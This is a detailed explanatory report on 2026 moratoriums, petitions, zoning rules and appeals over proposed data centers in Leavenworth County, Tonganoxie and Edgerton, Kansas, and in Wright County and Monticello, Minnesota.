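Stieben, Smith and Culbertson were the three commissioners who were leaving. Neither Stieben nor Smith had sought reelection to the commission, and both had lost primaries that same week, Smith for lieutenant governor and Stieben, by fewer than 30 votes, for a seat in the Kansas House. Reid and Dove, the two members who would stay, voted against the extension.

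| Commissioner | Extend the moratorium (August 5) | Reconsider a moratorium (August 12) | Leaves in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stieben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smith | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Culbertson | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dove | No | Yes | No |
| Reid | No | No | No |

Extending the moratorium carried less risk for the county than letting it lapse. The next board could easily have undone an extension, but it would have had few ways to reverse a data center's approval once the developer had its zoning and started building. There is a reasonable case for letting the outgoing board decide, since its members held full authority until January and had sat through the March session and worked on the draft rules, while the newcomers would be starting fresh. But the difference in risk did not depend on which board was better placed to judge the project.

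On August 12, two days after the moratorium expired, Stieben again moved to consider one. This time the motion passed 4–1, with only Reid opposed, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. Culbertson said he was open to another vote because Reid had taken part in the first one by teleconference, and Dove agreed. Reid's absence from the room had not affected the count, however, since she opposed a moratorium both times. The motion only committed the commissioners to take up the question at a later meeting and did not stop anyone from applying in the meantime.

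### The planning commission's delay

That evening about 100 opponents of the project filled the planning commission's meeting. The planners were considering a proposed "planned industrial technology district," a new type of zoning for hyperscale data centers and the power plants that serve them, along with standards for battery storage. Govly's *PC Meeting for August 12, 2026* (2026) mentions long public testimony about gaps in the draft. The planners voted 8–1 to postpone their recommendation until after a joint session with the county commission.

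Andrew Gribble cast the only vote against the delay. He warned that without a moratorium or new rules, someone could apply through the county's existing special use process. The chairman, Jeff Spink, replied that the planners could table such an application until the rules were ready, according to KCUR's *To stop a massive data center from moving in* (2026). Tabling would delay a decision, but it would not by itself subject an application filed under the old rules to the new ones.

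Steve Skeet, a planning commissioner, wrote on Facebook that most if not all of the planners were against the data center. Reid also warned the planners that a statement like that, when they might soon have an application before them, "sets the county up for a lawsuit." Officials who decide on a particular application are supposed to hear it with an open mind, and a developer that loses can use their earlier statements as evidence that they did not. Skeet told KCUR that he planned to listen to everyone, whatever his own opinion.

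### An application during the gap

Cloverleaf filed its application while no moratorium was in force. On August 12 the planners said they had received no application, and KCUR and the Lawrence Journal-World reported the same. One week later the county commission tabled the new moratorium because the project had already been submitted, according to Govly's *LV COUNTY KS 2026-08-19* (2026). A separate summary of the meeting, Govly's *BOCC Meeting for August 19, 2026* (2026), also refers to an existing application. The filing therefore probably arrived between the evening of August 12 and the August 19 meeting.

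Both summaries come from the same service, but later events support them. In December the county was preparing a zoning hearing for the Bluestem site, even though it had stopped accepting new data center applications in September.

If one of the three opponents had voted the other way on August 5, the county could have turned the application away until February, by which time it had rules. Instead, the commissioners spent part of August 19 debating whether a moratorium could still cover a project whose application had already been filed. They also asked the county's planning director to explain how a planned unit development works. In this type of zoning, the county approves a specific plan for a tract together with the zoning change.

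### The fiscal study

At the same meeting, the commissioners reviewed a study that estimated the gross revenue Bluestem would bring in, including property and sales taxes. Critics objected that the study left out the county's costs for infrastructure and services, so it could not show whether the county would gain money overall.

The study also did not account for tax incentives. Senate Bill 98 exempts qualifying data centers from state and local sales tax, so an estimate that counted sales tax on the servers and building materials would be too high.

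One of Govly's two summaries describes the study as funded by Cloverleaf, the developer, and the other describes it as commissioned by the county. Both are probably right. The commissioners considered the same arrangement that day for road engineering near the site, in which the county would contract with SMH Consultants and Cloverleaf would pay.

Cloverleaf paid for the study, which is a reason to check the assumptions but does not show that the revenue figures are wrong. The missing costs are a more serious problem, because gross figures are incomplete no matter who pays for the study. Commissioners also called for further work on property values and power use, and several residents asked for independent studies of the project's effects.

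### A second moratorium and a crowd of 1,100

The commission returned to the moratorium two weeks later. On September 3, Richmeier (2026) reported in *County imposes new data center moratorium* that commissioners had imposed a moratorium on new data center applications and approved another on battery energy projects. Because the data center moratorium covered new applications, it kept other developers out but left Bluestem's application in place.

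Kingman County's *Resolution No. 2026-R9* (2026), from February, likewise suspends only permits and zoning changes "submitted after this Resolution's effective date." The exemption for earlier applications made no difference in Kingman County if nobody had applied by then, but in Leavenworth County it covered the one project that residents were trying to stop.

On August 19, commissioners discussed holding meetings in Tonganoxie so that more residents could attend, according to Govly. They held a public forum at the county fairgrounds there on September 16. Attendance was 1,100, according to *1,100 turn out at meeting Wednesday against Project Bluestem data center proposal* (Gamboa, 2026). The building had 200 chairs and standing room for another 550, so hundreds of those attending would not have fit inside at once. About 65 people spoke over nearly three hours.

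Stieben, Reid and Culbertson attended, and Dove and Smith did not. According to the Tonganoxie Mirror, the three who attended told the crowd that they had their own concerns about the project, many of which speakers had raised, and that they would do more research. This was a change in tone for Reid and Culbertson, who had both voted in August to let the moratorium expire. Neither said how they would vote on Bluestem.

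### The rules of December 2

The county commission approved its data center regulations on December 2, after about an hour of public testimony and another hour of discussion. Kaminski reports four main parts:

- **A new zoning district.** In the August draft this was the planned industrial technology district. If it works as planned districts usually do, a developer must ask the county to rezone its land, and the county reviews the project's plan at the same time.
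- **A decommissioning plan.** When a data center closes, its above-ground equipment and materials have to go, though some built-in infrastructure and roads may stay. The site must be restored to match its original environment.
- **A maximum sound level.** Kaminski does not give the number, so it is unclear whether the 75 decibels from the June draft survived.
- **Extra requirements for power plants.** These matter for Bluestem in particular, because its plan includes one.

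Reid said she was glad the county had acted on decommissioning, which she had considered important from the start. It may be the part of the regulations with the longest effect on a rural county, since a data center that closes in 30 years could otherwise leave an empty shell on former ranch land. Stieben called the regulations progress but saw room for improvement. He argued that data center developers "prey" on rural areas because land there is cheaper and often unregulated. He also blamed Senate Bill 98, saying the county would not be having the discussion without it.

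The regulations do not apply retroactively, so Bluestem does not have to meet them. Cloverleaf has some reason to comply voluntarily, because the county commission can still refuse the zoning, and a written promise to meet the sound limit or pay for decommissioning could win over an undecided commissioner. The commission could also press for the same terms in a development agreement. The new regulations would apply in full if Cloverleaf withdrew its application and filed a new one after the September moratorium, and could also do so if a future operator changed the design enough to require a new approval.

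### Bluestem in early December

The planning commission was due to hold its hearing on the Bluestem site in the week of December 7. Its recommendation will not bind the county commission, which normally needs three of its five votes to approve a project. But according to KCUR, if the owners of 20% of the neighboring land sign a protest petition, a special use permit needs approval from three-fourths of the commission. That means four votes, so two commissioners could block the project. Kansas law sets the same three-fourths threshold for rezonings.

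KCUR reports that Cloverleaf previously gave up on a project in Wisconsin after failing to win enough support from residents and the local government. In Kansas, it has more reason to stay because it has a pending application and an exemption from the new rules. The state could still intervene, since Governor-elect Cindy Holscher has proposed a temporary statewide moratorium on new data centers.

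The August dispute over outgoing commissioners could also return. Stieben, Smith and Culbertson will take part if the county commission votes on Bluestem before mid-January. After that, their three successors will hold a majority of the seats.

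## Tonganoxie, Kansas: a petition for 18 months, and the Kansas ballot votes

On May 18, 2026, five days after Leavenworth County adopted its 90-day moratorium, residents of Tonganoxie, a city of nearly 6,500, asked their city council for one lasting 18 months. Project Bluestem, the data center they wanted to slow down, would be built south of the city on land zoned by the county. There is no record that the council acted on the petition. Data center bans were on the November ballot in four other Kansas cities, and voters approved all of them.

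### What the city controls

Tonganoxie's council has no say over Bluestem's zoning, but a city normally decides whether to extend its water and sewer lines to customers outside its limits, and whether to annex land when an owner asks.

The petition, which concerned the first of these powers, was to request an 18-month moratorium on "any services" to such a center, according to Linenberger (2026), in *Tonganoxie group against data center airs concerns*. Refusing services might not achieve much. Evergy would supply the electricity, and Cloverleaf, the developer, expects the finished data center to use little water. A city need not supply the initial cooling liquid either. Compass Datacenters plans to truck it in for its proposed campus near Topeka, according to News From The States' *Kansans fear impacts of data centers despite promise of economic benefits* (2026). Without city lines, though,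 Cloverleaf would need another source of everyday water and a way to treat sewage, which could add cost and delay.

Annexation could matter more, because it would bring the site under city zoning. A Miami County resident described this happening in Osawatomie, about an hour's drive south of Tonganoxie, in testimony published by the Kansas Legislature (2026). The county had a moratorium on solar and wind farms, but the city annexed unincorporated land and applied its own zoning. The resident wanted lawmakers to prohibit data centers on that land. Linenberger's account of the Tonganoxie petition mentions services but not annexation. No public request from Cloverleaf for either has surfaced.

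### The petition and the council

The group behind the petition, Tonganoxie Citizens Against Bluestem, started on Facebook. About 150 people came to its kickoff meeting on April 26, where the organizer, Rebecca Davis, said the petition needed 300 signatures from registered voters living inside the city limits. That rule excluded the site's rural neighbors, who would live closest to the data center.

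*Tonganoxie residents submit petition for 18-month moratorium on data centers* (Ledonne, 2026) reports that Davis and other residents gathered "hundreds" of signatures. Without an exact count, it is unclear whether they reached 300. Davis told Ledonne that she did not want residents to be "the guinea pigs for data centers." Kara Lowe, president of the KC Tech Council, a regional industry group, agreed that communities should ask hard questions and that not every project deserved approval. But she called moratoriums a misstep that could slow American technology and thought stopping entirely was riskier than working through the details.

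At the May 18 meeting, the council acknowledged the county's moratorium and discussed the need for more study and community input, but took no vote on the data center, according to Govly's *Tonganoxie City Council Meeting 2026-05-18* (2026). That summary describes the petition as seeking a moratorium on the data center's approval, but the April wording about services fits the city's powers better.

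Several residents raised health and environmental concerns during the open part of a June council meeting. *Data center discussed at Tonganoxie City Council meeting* (Linenberger, 2026) reports no council action on the petition. By late August, residents were raising money for a legal fight over the project, News From The States reported. About 150 people rallied in Tonganoxie on October 4 (Gamboa, 2026, *'We're going to win this'*). No vote on the petition had been reported by early December. The moratorium would have lasted until November 2027 if the council had adopted it on the night it received the petition.

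### When a petition forces a vote

Kansas law gives some petitions much more force than the Tonganoxie petition has had so far. O'Shea Becker (2026) reports in *Can Kansas voters block data centers?* that residents in several cities have tried to ban data centers using a state statute, K.S.A. 12-3013. It lets a city's voters propose an ordinance, and if enough of them sign the petition, the council has to pass the ordinance or hold an election.

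The Kansas Legislature's statute *Petition for proposed ordinance* (2023) requires signatures equal to a share of the turnout at the last regular city election: 25% in cities of the first class, generally the larger ones, and 40% in all others. Tonganoxie's target of 300 signatures would be 40% of about 750 voters, a believable turnout for a city its size. Davis's group may have had this statute in mind, although 300 could also have been a round number.

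Once the clerk certifies a valid petition, the council has 20 days to pass the ordinance unchanged. If it does not, it must call a special election, unless a regular city election is due within 90 days. A simple majority makes the ordinance binding, and the mayor cannot veto it.

For the next 10 years, the council cannot repeal or amend the ordinance on its own, though it can ask voters to do so at a regular city election. Unless an ordinance has its own end date, it stays in force after 10 years, and the council regains the power to change it. The common description of these measures as "10-year bans" is therefore imprecise.

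If the Tonganoxie petition had met these requirements, the 20 days would probably have run out during the summer. There is no report of the clerk certifying it, the council calling an election or anyone suing to force one. Most likely, the petition never qualified under the statute, or the city treated it as an ordinary request.

The statute excludes three kinds of ordinances: administrative ones, those for public improvements funded by special assessments on property owners, and those for which another law already provides a referendum or election. The disputes over data centers have mostly been about the first exclusion. Broadly, an ordinance is legislative if it sets a policy and administrative if it carries one out. The Kansas Attorney General (1999) concluded that creating a fire safety program was legislative but choosing where to put the fire stations was administrative, so residents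 could not use a petition to pick a site.

Land use is harder to classify. In 2023, a Johnson County judge ruled that a petition on rezoning was administrative and therefore invalid, according to the City of Prairie Village. Edgerton similarly argued that the data center ban its residents petitioned for would in effect be a zoning restriction, according to the Johnson County Post's *Judge dismisses Edgerton’s lawsuit against residents who filed anti-data center petition* (2026). But a ban on every large data center in a city is a general policy, much more like creating the fire program than choosing the site of one station. Edgerton's comparison still has some force, since both a ban and a zoning ordinance determine what an owner may build.

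A Tonganoxie ordinance that refused services to all large data centers would have a better chance under this test than one that named Bluestem. But the statute applies only to city governments, so residents could not use it to make the Leavenworth County Commission hold a vote.

### The Osawatomie petition

A petition against a data center failed in Osawatomie, a city of about 4,000. In January 2026, the city signed a predevelopment agreement that gave Alcove Development, a company from Lawrence, major tax breaks and the exclusive right to develop a data center at a site. Troy Harp, who lives beside the site, and his neighbors collected signatures against the project. Gamboa reported in the spring that their petition had been ruled invalid, but did not say who made the ruling or why. No other public account of the reason has surfaced.

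The petition would have had to pass three tests under the statute:

- **Signatures.** Osawatomie's organizers would have needed the 40% share, and only city voters counted. Opponents came from across the county, so a long list of names could still have fallen short.
- **Form.** The petition had to come with a proposed ordinance and ask the council to pass it or put it to a vote. The attorney general's 1999 opinion adds that it must contain the question as it would appear on the ballot. A statement opposing the data center would not have been enough.
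- **Subject.** A measure against one project on one site risks being administrative, much like the rezoning petition in Prairie Village.

Any of these, or a simpler defect in the paperwork, could explain the ruling. Osawatomie therefore does not prove that Kansans cannot ban data centers by petition.

Harp then began drafting a moratorium for the council to adopt, modeled on the one Miami County had passed earlier in the year. This avoided the signature rules but required the support of a council that had already made a deal with the developer. Techstrong IT, a trade publication, reported that he also shared his petition language with opponents in other Kansas towns. It also reported that the project could exceed 500 MW on 283 acres and might bring in enough money to eliminate local property taxes. In the spring, Gamboa had said the site was 115 acres. *Data center proposal moves forward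 in Osawatomie, Kansas, despite neighbor pushback* (Ledonne, 2026) reported that the project, by then nearly 300 acres, moved closer to construction at the end of November.

### Four cities vote for bans

Voters in Americus, El Dorado, Emporia and Ottawa approved some form of temporary data center ban on November 3, Kaminski reports. The petitions across Kansas generally targeted data centers that would draw more than 10 MW at their peak or use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to Techstrong IT, though the wording varied by city. A ban with a 10 MW threshold would cover projects less than a hundredth the size of Bluestem.

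In Emporia, opponents began gathering signatures while the city was still considering a data center. News From The States reported that about 60 people spoke at a planning commission hearing on June 23, and that opinion ran five to one against the proposals. The petition asked for a ban on "high-impact" data centers. After its signatures were certified in July, the city commission voted unanimously to ask a court whether the measure could legally go forward. A Lyon County judge ordered the city to put it to voters, but Techstrong IT reported before the election that the ordinance could not take effect while the litigation continued.

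One of Emporia's commissioners was also suing residents to block a separate petition to recall an official. The defendants included Jay Vehige and Haley Radford, who had circulated the data center petition, according to the Kansas Press Association's *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (2026).

El Dorado's organizers submitted about 700 signatures for restrictions on data centers and certain battery storage systems. The city argued that the measure was administrative, but in mid-August a district court ruled that the proposed data center ban was legislative and therefore eligible for the petition process. This is the clearest answer so far to the cities' main objection, but a district court ruling does not settle the question statewide.

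Ottawa's petition qualified on August 7 with the required 658 signatures, KSHB 41 reported. On their lawyers' advice, the city commissioners did not act within the 20 days, and residents sued. A judge put the question on the ballot and left the ordinance's validity for a later ruling. *Ottawa residents win case against city* (O'Shea Becker, 2026) reports that he ruled on October 20 for Ottawa United, the group behind the petition. Voters "overwhelmingly" approved a 10-year ban on hyperscale data centers inside the city limits, according to a KSHB 41 report quoted by the local politics blog Tony's Kansas City in *Ottawa, Kansas Against Data Center* (2026).

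Kaminski lists Americus, a small town near Emporia, among the four cities but does not give the wording or length of its ban. No exact vote counts for the four cities have been found.

All of these are city ordinances, so a developer can still look for land just outside the city limits, as Cloverleaf did near Tonganoxie.

### Proposals for the whole state

A statewide moratorium could close that gap by covering both cities and counties. Governor-elect Cindy Holscher, a Democrat, has proposed a temporary one on new data centers. Kaminski's December report gives no length or size threshold for it, and according to the report, nobody had yet proposed statewide regulations. A halt on new applications would probably not affect Bluestem, because Cloverleaf has already filed, but a halt on new approvals or construction could stop it.

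The outgoing governor, Laura Kelly, opposed a statewide moratorium in August. She told Kansas Reflector that it would take decisions away from cities and counties, which she considered best placed to respond to residents' concerns. She offered local governments technical help from the state instead. But under local control, Ottawa's voters could ban hyperscale data centers in their city, while people living near Tailgate Ranch have to rely on the county commission.

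The Kansas Livestock Association, which has about 5,600 members, took a narrower position at its annual convention in November. In its resolution, the association supports laws protecting landowners who are next to a data center but not part of the project. It also calls for compliance with state water law and for decommissioning plans with enough money to restore the land for farming. It urges developers and local governments to favor closed-loop cooling.

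The association did not call for a moratorium. Aaron Popelka, its legislative affairs director, told Kaminski that members were divided, with some seeing a chance to sell land and others worrying about the effects on their own operations. The resolution leaves members free to sell to a developer but asks for protection for neighboring ranchers.

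## Edgerton, Kansas: a site plan tabled, denied and then approved

Edgerton is a small city in southern Johnson County, on the southwestern edge of the Kansas City area. DAMAC Digital, a Dubai company, wants to turn an empty warehouse there into a data center. The city's planning commission put off a decision on the site plan on May 12, 2026, and denied it on June 9. The city council reversed the denial on July 16. Edgerton's zoning already allowed data centers on the land, so officials had to decide whether the plan met the city's written standards, regardless of what they or residents thought of the project.

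### The warehouse and its new equipment

The building is in Logistics Park Kansas City, an industrial park between a rail freight terminal and Interstate 35. It dates from 2016 and covers 378,038 square feet, according to the staff report from the Edgerton Planning Commission (2026). DAMAC owns it and the 53.79 acres around it. The company plans less than 5,000 square feet of new buildings but would also add a substation, a switching station for the utility Evergy, and 60 diesel generators.

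Johnson County Post's *Edgerton denies Logistics Park data center proposal, as city weighs broader moratorium* (2026) puts the cost at $860 million. In June, DAMAC put it at $700 million and estimated 15 to 30 permanent jobs. Neither source explains the difference.

DAMAC's application did not state how much power the data center would draw, and the company would not tell Ledonne in May. The minutes of the June and July meetings give no figure either. City administrator Beth Linn told Ledonne that the project was not hyperscale because it would use an existing industrial building, although the definition can also depend on energy use. The project's 60 generators suggest a large load. Big data centers commonly use generators of 2 to 3 MW each, so 60 could probably back up roughly 100 MW or more, even with some held in reserve. A 100 MW load would be about twice the threshold for New York's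 freeze on state permits.

Chelsea Kulhanek, who leads DAMAC's land development, described a closed-loop cooling system that would need one fill of 615,000 gallons, about 400,000 of them water and the rest apparently propylene glycol, a type of antifreeze. Employees would use another 2,500 gallons of water a day. She said an evaporative system for a data center this size would use about 30 million gallons a month, according to the Edgerton Planning Commission's *June 9, 2026 Minutes* (2026). DAMAC's fill is more than ten times the one Cloverleaf expects for Project Bluestem, even though Bluestem may be a much larger data center. The two companies may therefore be counting different parts of their cooling systems.

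Some residents feared that DAMAC would switch to evaporative cooling later. The company's public Q&A allowed for "additional technologies, as needed." Kulhanek replied in June that a switch would change the site so much that DAMAC would need new approval from the planning commission, as well as approval from the water and sewer providers.

The generators would stand in four groups of 15 beside the warehouse, behind concrete walls up to 35 feet high. DAMAC would test four at a time for up to 30 minutes each month. If it ran the tests one after another, they would take up to 7.5 hours a month. The company offered to test only on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m.

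DAMAC hired Barr Engineering to model the noise on a peak summer day, with the cooling equipment running. The nearest home is about 1,500 feet away.

| Situation | Decibels at the nearest home | Decibels at the property line |
|---|---:|---:|
| No generators running | 46 | 55 |
| Monthly generator test | 47 | 65 |
| Annual test at full load | 51 | Below 70 |

None of these cases covers a power outage, when many more generators would run at once.

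### Why the city had little room to refuse

On April 3, 2025, more than a year before the first hearing, Edgerton's development services director wrote in a letter that the Logistics Park zoning district allowed data centers by right. DAMAC's lawyers quote the letter in their appeal brief, which is part of the City of Edgerton's *Special City Council Meeting Packet* (2026).

The lawyers called data centers "explicitly permitted," but the staff report suggests that the city was interpreting a broader category. Planners treated the project as a warehousing and distribution center, a category that also includes freight terminals. They noted that the district allows similar uses, such as internet service providers and broadcasting stations.

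This interpretation largely determined what followed. If staff had decided that a data center was too different from a warehouse to fit the category, DAMAC would probably have needed a rezoning or a code change, and the council could then have considered whether the project was good for Edgerton.

The city also had a chance to change its rules before DAMAC submitted its site plan in April 2026. It was already rewriting its development code, and in March the planning commission recommended new landscaping and building standards for two other industrial districts. The minutes of that discussion do not mention data centers.

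Edgerton judges a site plan against eight standards. They cover the site's capacity, utilities, stormwater, vehicle access, planning and engineering, architecture, landscaping, and consistency with the city's comprehensive plan and other adopted policies. None mentions noise or electric rates. Each zoning district also has numerical limits, and staff found that DAMAC's plan met them. Buildings would cover about 16% of the land, against a limit of 50%. The margin was narrowest for open space, with 52% in the plan and a required minimum of 50%.

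City attorney Todd Luckman told the planning commission that DAMAC could sue if the commissioners denied a site plan that followed the code. In 2001, the Kansas Court of Appeals held in *Rodrock Enterprises v. City of Olathe* that a city cannot properly refuse a plat (a map of property lines) that meets all the city's regulations. Luckman advised the commissioners to treat the site plan the same way.

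### May 12: approval of the plat, delay of the site plan

More than 75 people came to the hearing. Fifteen spoke against the data center and two spoke for it, according to the Johnson County Post's *Residents say ‘just deny’ latest data center plan*. The opponents' concerns included water, electric bills, diesel fumes and noise. Shane Mizer, a resident for 25 years, asked how long nearby Hillsdale Lake could supply both a data center and a growing population. James Oltman, president of the economic development group Elevate Edgerton, argued that the project would bring less truck traffic than an ordinary warehouse. Mizer answered that there would be little traffic because there would be few jobs.

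Kelly Johnson, a council member in nearby Gardner speaking for herself, objected to approval by right, arguing that industrial zoning should not automatically justify every industrial use, particularly when the long-term effects are uncertain. She also said she had found little independent research, because many of the studies on both sides came from groups with a financial or political interest. Her argument was a good reason to change the zoning, but the commissioners could not use it to reject a site plan under the existing code.

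They voted 4–0 to approve the plat, which joined DAMAC's three parcels into one lot. The site plan took much longer, and the Edgerton Planning Commission's *May 12, 2026 Minutes* (2026) show members looking for a lawful way to delay or refuse it.

Commissioner Adam Draskovich asked how loud the generators would be. DAMAC had no figures because it was still choosing its equipment. Draskovich moved to deny the plan, citing the zoning district's stated purpose of limiting noise, but withdrew the motion after Luckman told him a denial had to rest on one of the eight standards. Jeremy Little then moved to table the plan until DAMAC supplied decibel readings. The chair, Tina Mathos, ruled the motion out of order because the district had no decibel limit for a permitted use. Draskovich had found limits of 60 and 70 decibels in the code, but they applied to conditional uses.

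Ray Soemer, who said the commissioners were all uncomfortable with parts of the project, moved to approve it because nobody had identified a standard it failed to meet. Draskovich said he had no choice but to second the motion, then voted against it. Little also voted no, and the motion failed 2–2.

Luckman then suggested that the fifth standard, which requires good land planning and site engineering, might be broad enough to cover questions about the generators' design, including their noise. The commission tabled the plan 4–0 on that basis. But Luckman warned the members that, without a decibel limit in the code, they would only be gathering information. Even a noise study with much worse results would probably not have given them grounds for denial.

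### June 9: the fuel tanks

DAMAC returned with its noise model, but Draskovich raised a different problem. Edgerton requires exterior fuel tanks in the Logistics Park district to be below ground. He asked whether the generators would be above ground, and Kulhanek confirmed they would. Draskovich then moved to deny the plan because the diesel tanks built into the generators' bases would also be above ground.

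Kulhanek asked for a five-minute recess. When she returned, she said DAMAC would move the tanks underground. City staff later wrote that she had offered to accept this as a condition of approval and that Draskovich had rejected the offer.

Luckman again told Draskovich to base the motion on one of the eight standards. Draskovich chose the eighth, arguing that the plan was inconsistent with the comprehensive plan and other adopted city policies. The commission denied the site plan 3–2. Little and Jordyn Mueller voted with Draskovich, and Mathos and Soemer voted against the denial. Mueller had missed the May meeting, so her vote broke the earlier tie. The Johnson County Post reported that the denial was based on the fifth standard, but the minutes record the eighth.

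Residents cheered. One of them, Kellie Wakefield, called the denial "a short-term victory" and told the Johnson County Post that Edgerton needed more specific rules.

DAMAC appealed the next day. It also filed a second site plan that showed the tanks underground. Its lawyers later explained that the company wanted an application on file in case the city adopted a moratorium.

### The rejected moratorium

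The city council considered a six-month moratorium on applications for buildings used mainly as data centers. Staff would have used the time for research and possible zoning changes. The council rejected it 3–2. According to KCUR's *Edgerton approves data center over planning commission’s rejection and residents’ objections* (2026), the vote was on June 15, although the Johnson County Post had expected it on June 11.

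The moratorium would probably not have stopped DAMAC, which had already filed its appeal and its second application. It would have mattered more for the next developer, because without a change to the code, the owner of any other warehouse in the same zoning district could propose a data center and argue that the city had to judge it by the same standards.

Residents also petitioned for a ban on "high impact" data centers in the city, and the City of Edgerton's *Amended Agenda 07.23.2026* (2026) lists their proposed ordinance. A judge dismissed the city's lawsuit against the petitioners, but Edgerton was not among the four Kansas cities that voted on bans in November.

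The council may still change the rules. The City of Edgerton's *Final Packet 08.13.2026* (2026) includes an agenda item on a development code update and public engagement about "emerging industries," which presumably include data centers. If so, Edgerton, like Lancaster County, Nebraska, chose to work on its rules without a pause.

### July 16: the council reverses the denial

The planning commission normally makes the final decision on site plans in Edgerton, and the council became involved only because DAMAC appealed. Banks explained in *City Council to Hear Appeal on Proposed DAMAC Digital Solutions Data Center* that council members would act in a quasi-judicial role, somewhat like judges, and decide whether the denial was legal and reasonable. They would hear no public comment. Under the city's written procedure, they were to disregard noise, water pollution and other issues that had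 not been reasons for the denial.

This test favored the planning commission in one respect, because under Kansas law a decision is unreasonable only if it falls outside "the realm of fair debate." In a statement defending the denial, the city argued that the commissioners did not have to accept DAMAC's last-minute offer. It also warned that if they had approved a plan with above-ground tanks, a court might later have stopped the city from enforcing its own rule.

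Charles Renner, DAMAC's lawyer, made several arguments for reversal:

- **The wrong standard.** The depth of a fuel tank is not part of an "overall development pattern," the phrase used in the eighth standard. He also argued that "adopted City policies" did not include zoning rules, because other parts of the code list policies and ordinances separately.
- **No permission to break the rule.** DAMAC would have had to bury the tanks even if the commission had approved the plan without mentioning them.
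- **Unequal treatment.** Staff had found other defects, including substation lighting that was too bright at the property line, and had dealt with them through conditions.
- **No warning.** Nobody had raised the tanks until just before the June vote.

The comparison with the lighting was probably his best argument, because DAMAC had agreed to fix both problems. But he overstated it when he wrote that the commission had resolved the other defects. Staff had only recommended conditions for them, and the commission never approved the site plan. His complaint about the lack of warning was weaker, because DAMAC had acknowledged the underground rule in writing in April, and that rule requires a final site plan to show the tanks.

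The two sides also disagreed about where the plan had placed the tanks. Renner told the council that the application clearly put them below ground, and Luckman replied that DAMAC had told the commission they were above ground. City staff had concluded that the drawings and equipment sheets did not settle the question. The commission therefore had good reason to ask about the tanks, but it is less clear why the commission needed to deny the plan after DAMAC agreed to bury them.

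The council discussed the appeal privately for about 20 minutes, then reversed the denial 4–0, with Ron Conus absent. Josh Lewis based his motion on DAMAC's April application and its commitment to follow the zoning and building codes without exceptions, according to the City of Edgerton's *Minutes of City Council Special Session* (2026). The question before the council was whether the denial had been illegal or unreasonable, but his motion did not explain why it was either. Earlier in the meeting, he had responded to calls for him to abstain because of his job by saying he knew of no contract or financial interest connecting his employer to the project.

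Deb Lebakken gave the project's opponents the most direct answer of any council member that evening, saying she did not like the outcome but would follow the city's laws.

Kim Twente, who had spoken against the data center in May, said residents had elected the council to represent them and that it had ignored their pleas, KCUR reported. Her criticism applies better to the moratorium vote in June, when council members were free to act on residents' wishes, than to the July vote, when they were supposed to set those wishes aside and review the denial.

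### How Gardner's case differed

In early May, Beale Infrastructure, a California company, withdrew its application for a 300-acre data center in Gardner. The Johnson County Post reported that the city had announced it would not provide public incentives for the project. Gardner residents had opposed the data center too.

Gardner had leverage that Edgerton lacked. A city can refuse a tax incentive because it does not think the project is worth the money, without having to show that the developer failed a written standard. Beale's withdrawal suggests that its project depended on the incentives, although public opposition may also have contributed to the decision.

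DAMAC asked Edgerton only to approve its plat and site plan. It already owned the warehouse, which has a 10-year property tax abatement that ends in 2027. DAMAC would start paying the full tax in 2028, Ledonne reported. Edgerton therefore had no obvious way to stop the project by refusing a new incentive.

### The project since the appeal

DAMAC withdrew its second site plan after the council's decision. The company still needed a final plat, because the planning commission had barred improvements on the site until the council approved one. The commission canceled its August meeting when too few members could attend, then approved the final plat on September 8. The council approved it on September 24, the last step listed in the City of Edgerton's project timeline.

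The remaining approvals are mostly technical. Before DAMAC can get a building permit for the work outside the warehouse, it has to correct the substation lighting plan, revise its stormwater report, and obtain floodplain permits for a bridge on the access road. The Kansas Department of Health and Environment must also issue an air permit before DAMAC installs the generators.

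## Wright County, Minnesota: an emergency moratorium for the townships

Wright County is on the outer northwestern edge of the Twin Cities area. On May 19, 2026, its board of commissioners unanimously adopted a moratorium of up to one year on data center applications in the county's 18 townships. The commissioners wanted to have rules ready before any company proposed a data center there. The moratorium did not cover the project that residents were fighting that spring, a 550-acre campus at Monticello, because the city controls its approval. The city council adopted its own data center rules in April and will probably vote on the project on December 17.

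### The dispute in Monticello

The developer, Monticello Tech, wants to build south of 85th Street and east of Highway 25. In October 2025, the city council ordered a full environmental review of the site, according to *City Council Highlights October 13, 2025* (Trottier, 2025). The review was to compare a data center campus with light industrial use and propose ways to limit the harm from each. Four agencies and 78 individuals had already commented on its outline.

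The city was drafting zoning rules for data centers at the same time. The council passed them 4–1 in April 2026 after a nearly three-hour meeting, according to KRWC's *Monticello City Council Approves Ordinance Providing Guidelines for Potential Data Center Development*. Most speakers opposed the ordinance, and some residents wanted a moratorium instead. Mayor Lloyd Hilgart replied that the city had accepted no applications during the nine or ten months it spent on the rules, which made that period "a moratorium by default." But the city kept working on the environmental review of Monticello Tech's site during that period.

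The ordinance created a special zoning category, the data center planned unit development. Monticello Tech needs the council to rezone its land, so the council has much more discretion than Edgerton's council had over a data center its zoning already allowed. The City of Monticello says the ordinance sets criteria for approving or denying a project and standards for height, setbacks, noise and lighting.

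Council member Kip Christianson added larger setbacks from residential areas shortly before the vote. A data center must be at least 300 feet away if it is fully screened from view, or 700 feet if it is not. Tracy Hinz, who moved to approve the ordinance, said the city needed to diversify its tax base and that the decision was not about any one project. Charlotte Gabler cast the only vote against the ordinance.

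Homeowners near the site kept up their opposition in May. According to FOX 9's *Data center moratorium considered in Wright County as Monticello residents push back*, Andrew Sopher said everybody acknowledged the need for data centers, and the question was where to put them and how to govern them. The station also reported that nobody had identified the companies behind the proposals. The city had named Monticello Tech months earlier, so the station probably meant the companies that would use the data centers. Leavenworth County had the same lack of disclosure with Project Bluestem.

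### The vote of May 19

Commissioner Kirby Moynagh raised the idea of a county moratorium a couple of weeks before the vote. He wanted suitable setbacks in place in case a developer chose a township, so that the county would be "proactive instead of reactive," according to KRWC's *Wright County Board Approves Data Center Moratorium*. He expected the county to have plenty of resources over the following year.

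Fourteen people spoke at the public hearing, all in favor of the moratorium. Their concerns included water and electricity use, noise, light pollution and risks to aquifers.

County Ordinance 26-2 halts applications to build data centers in the townships, including townships that do their own planning and zoning. Minnesota townships can write their own zoning, but it generally cannot be looser than the county's. The ordinance gives the county up to one year to study data centers and adopt rules on when, where and how companies may build them. News reports mention no size threshold, so the moratorium apparently covers small data centers as well as hyperscale ones.

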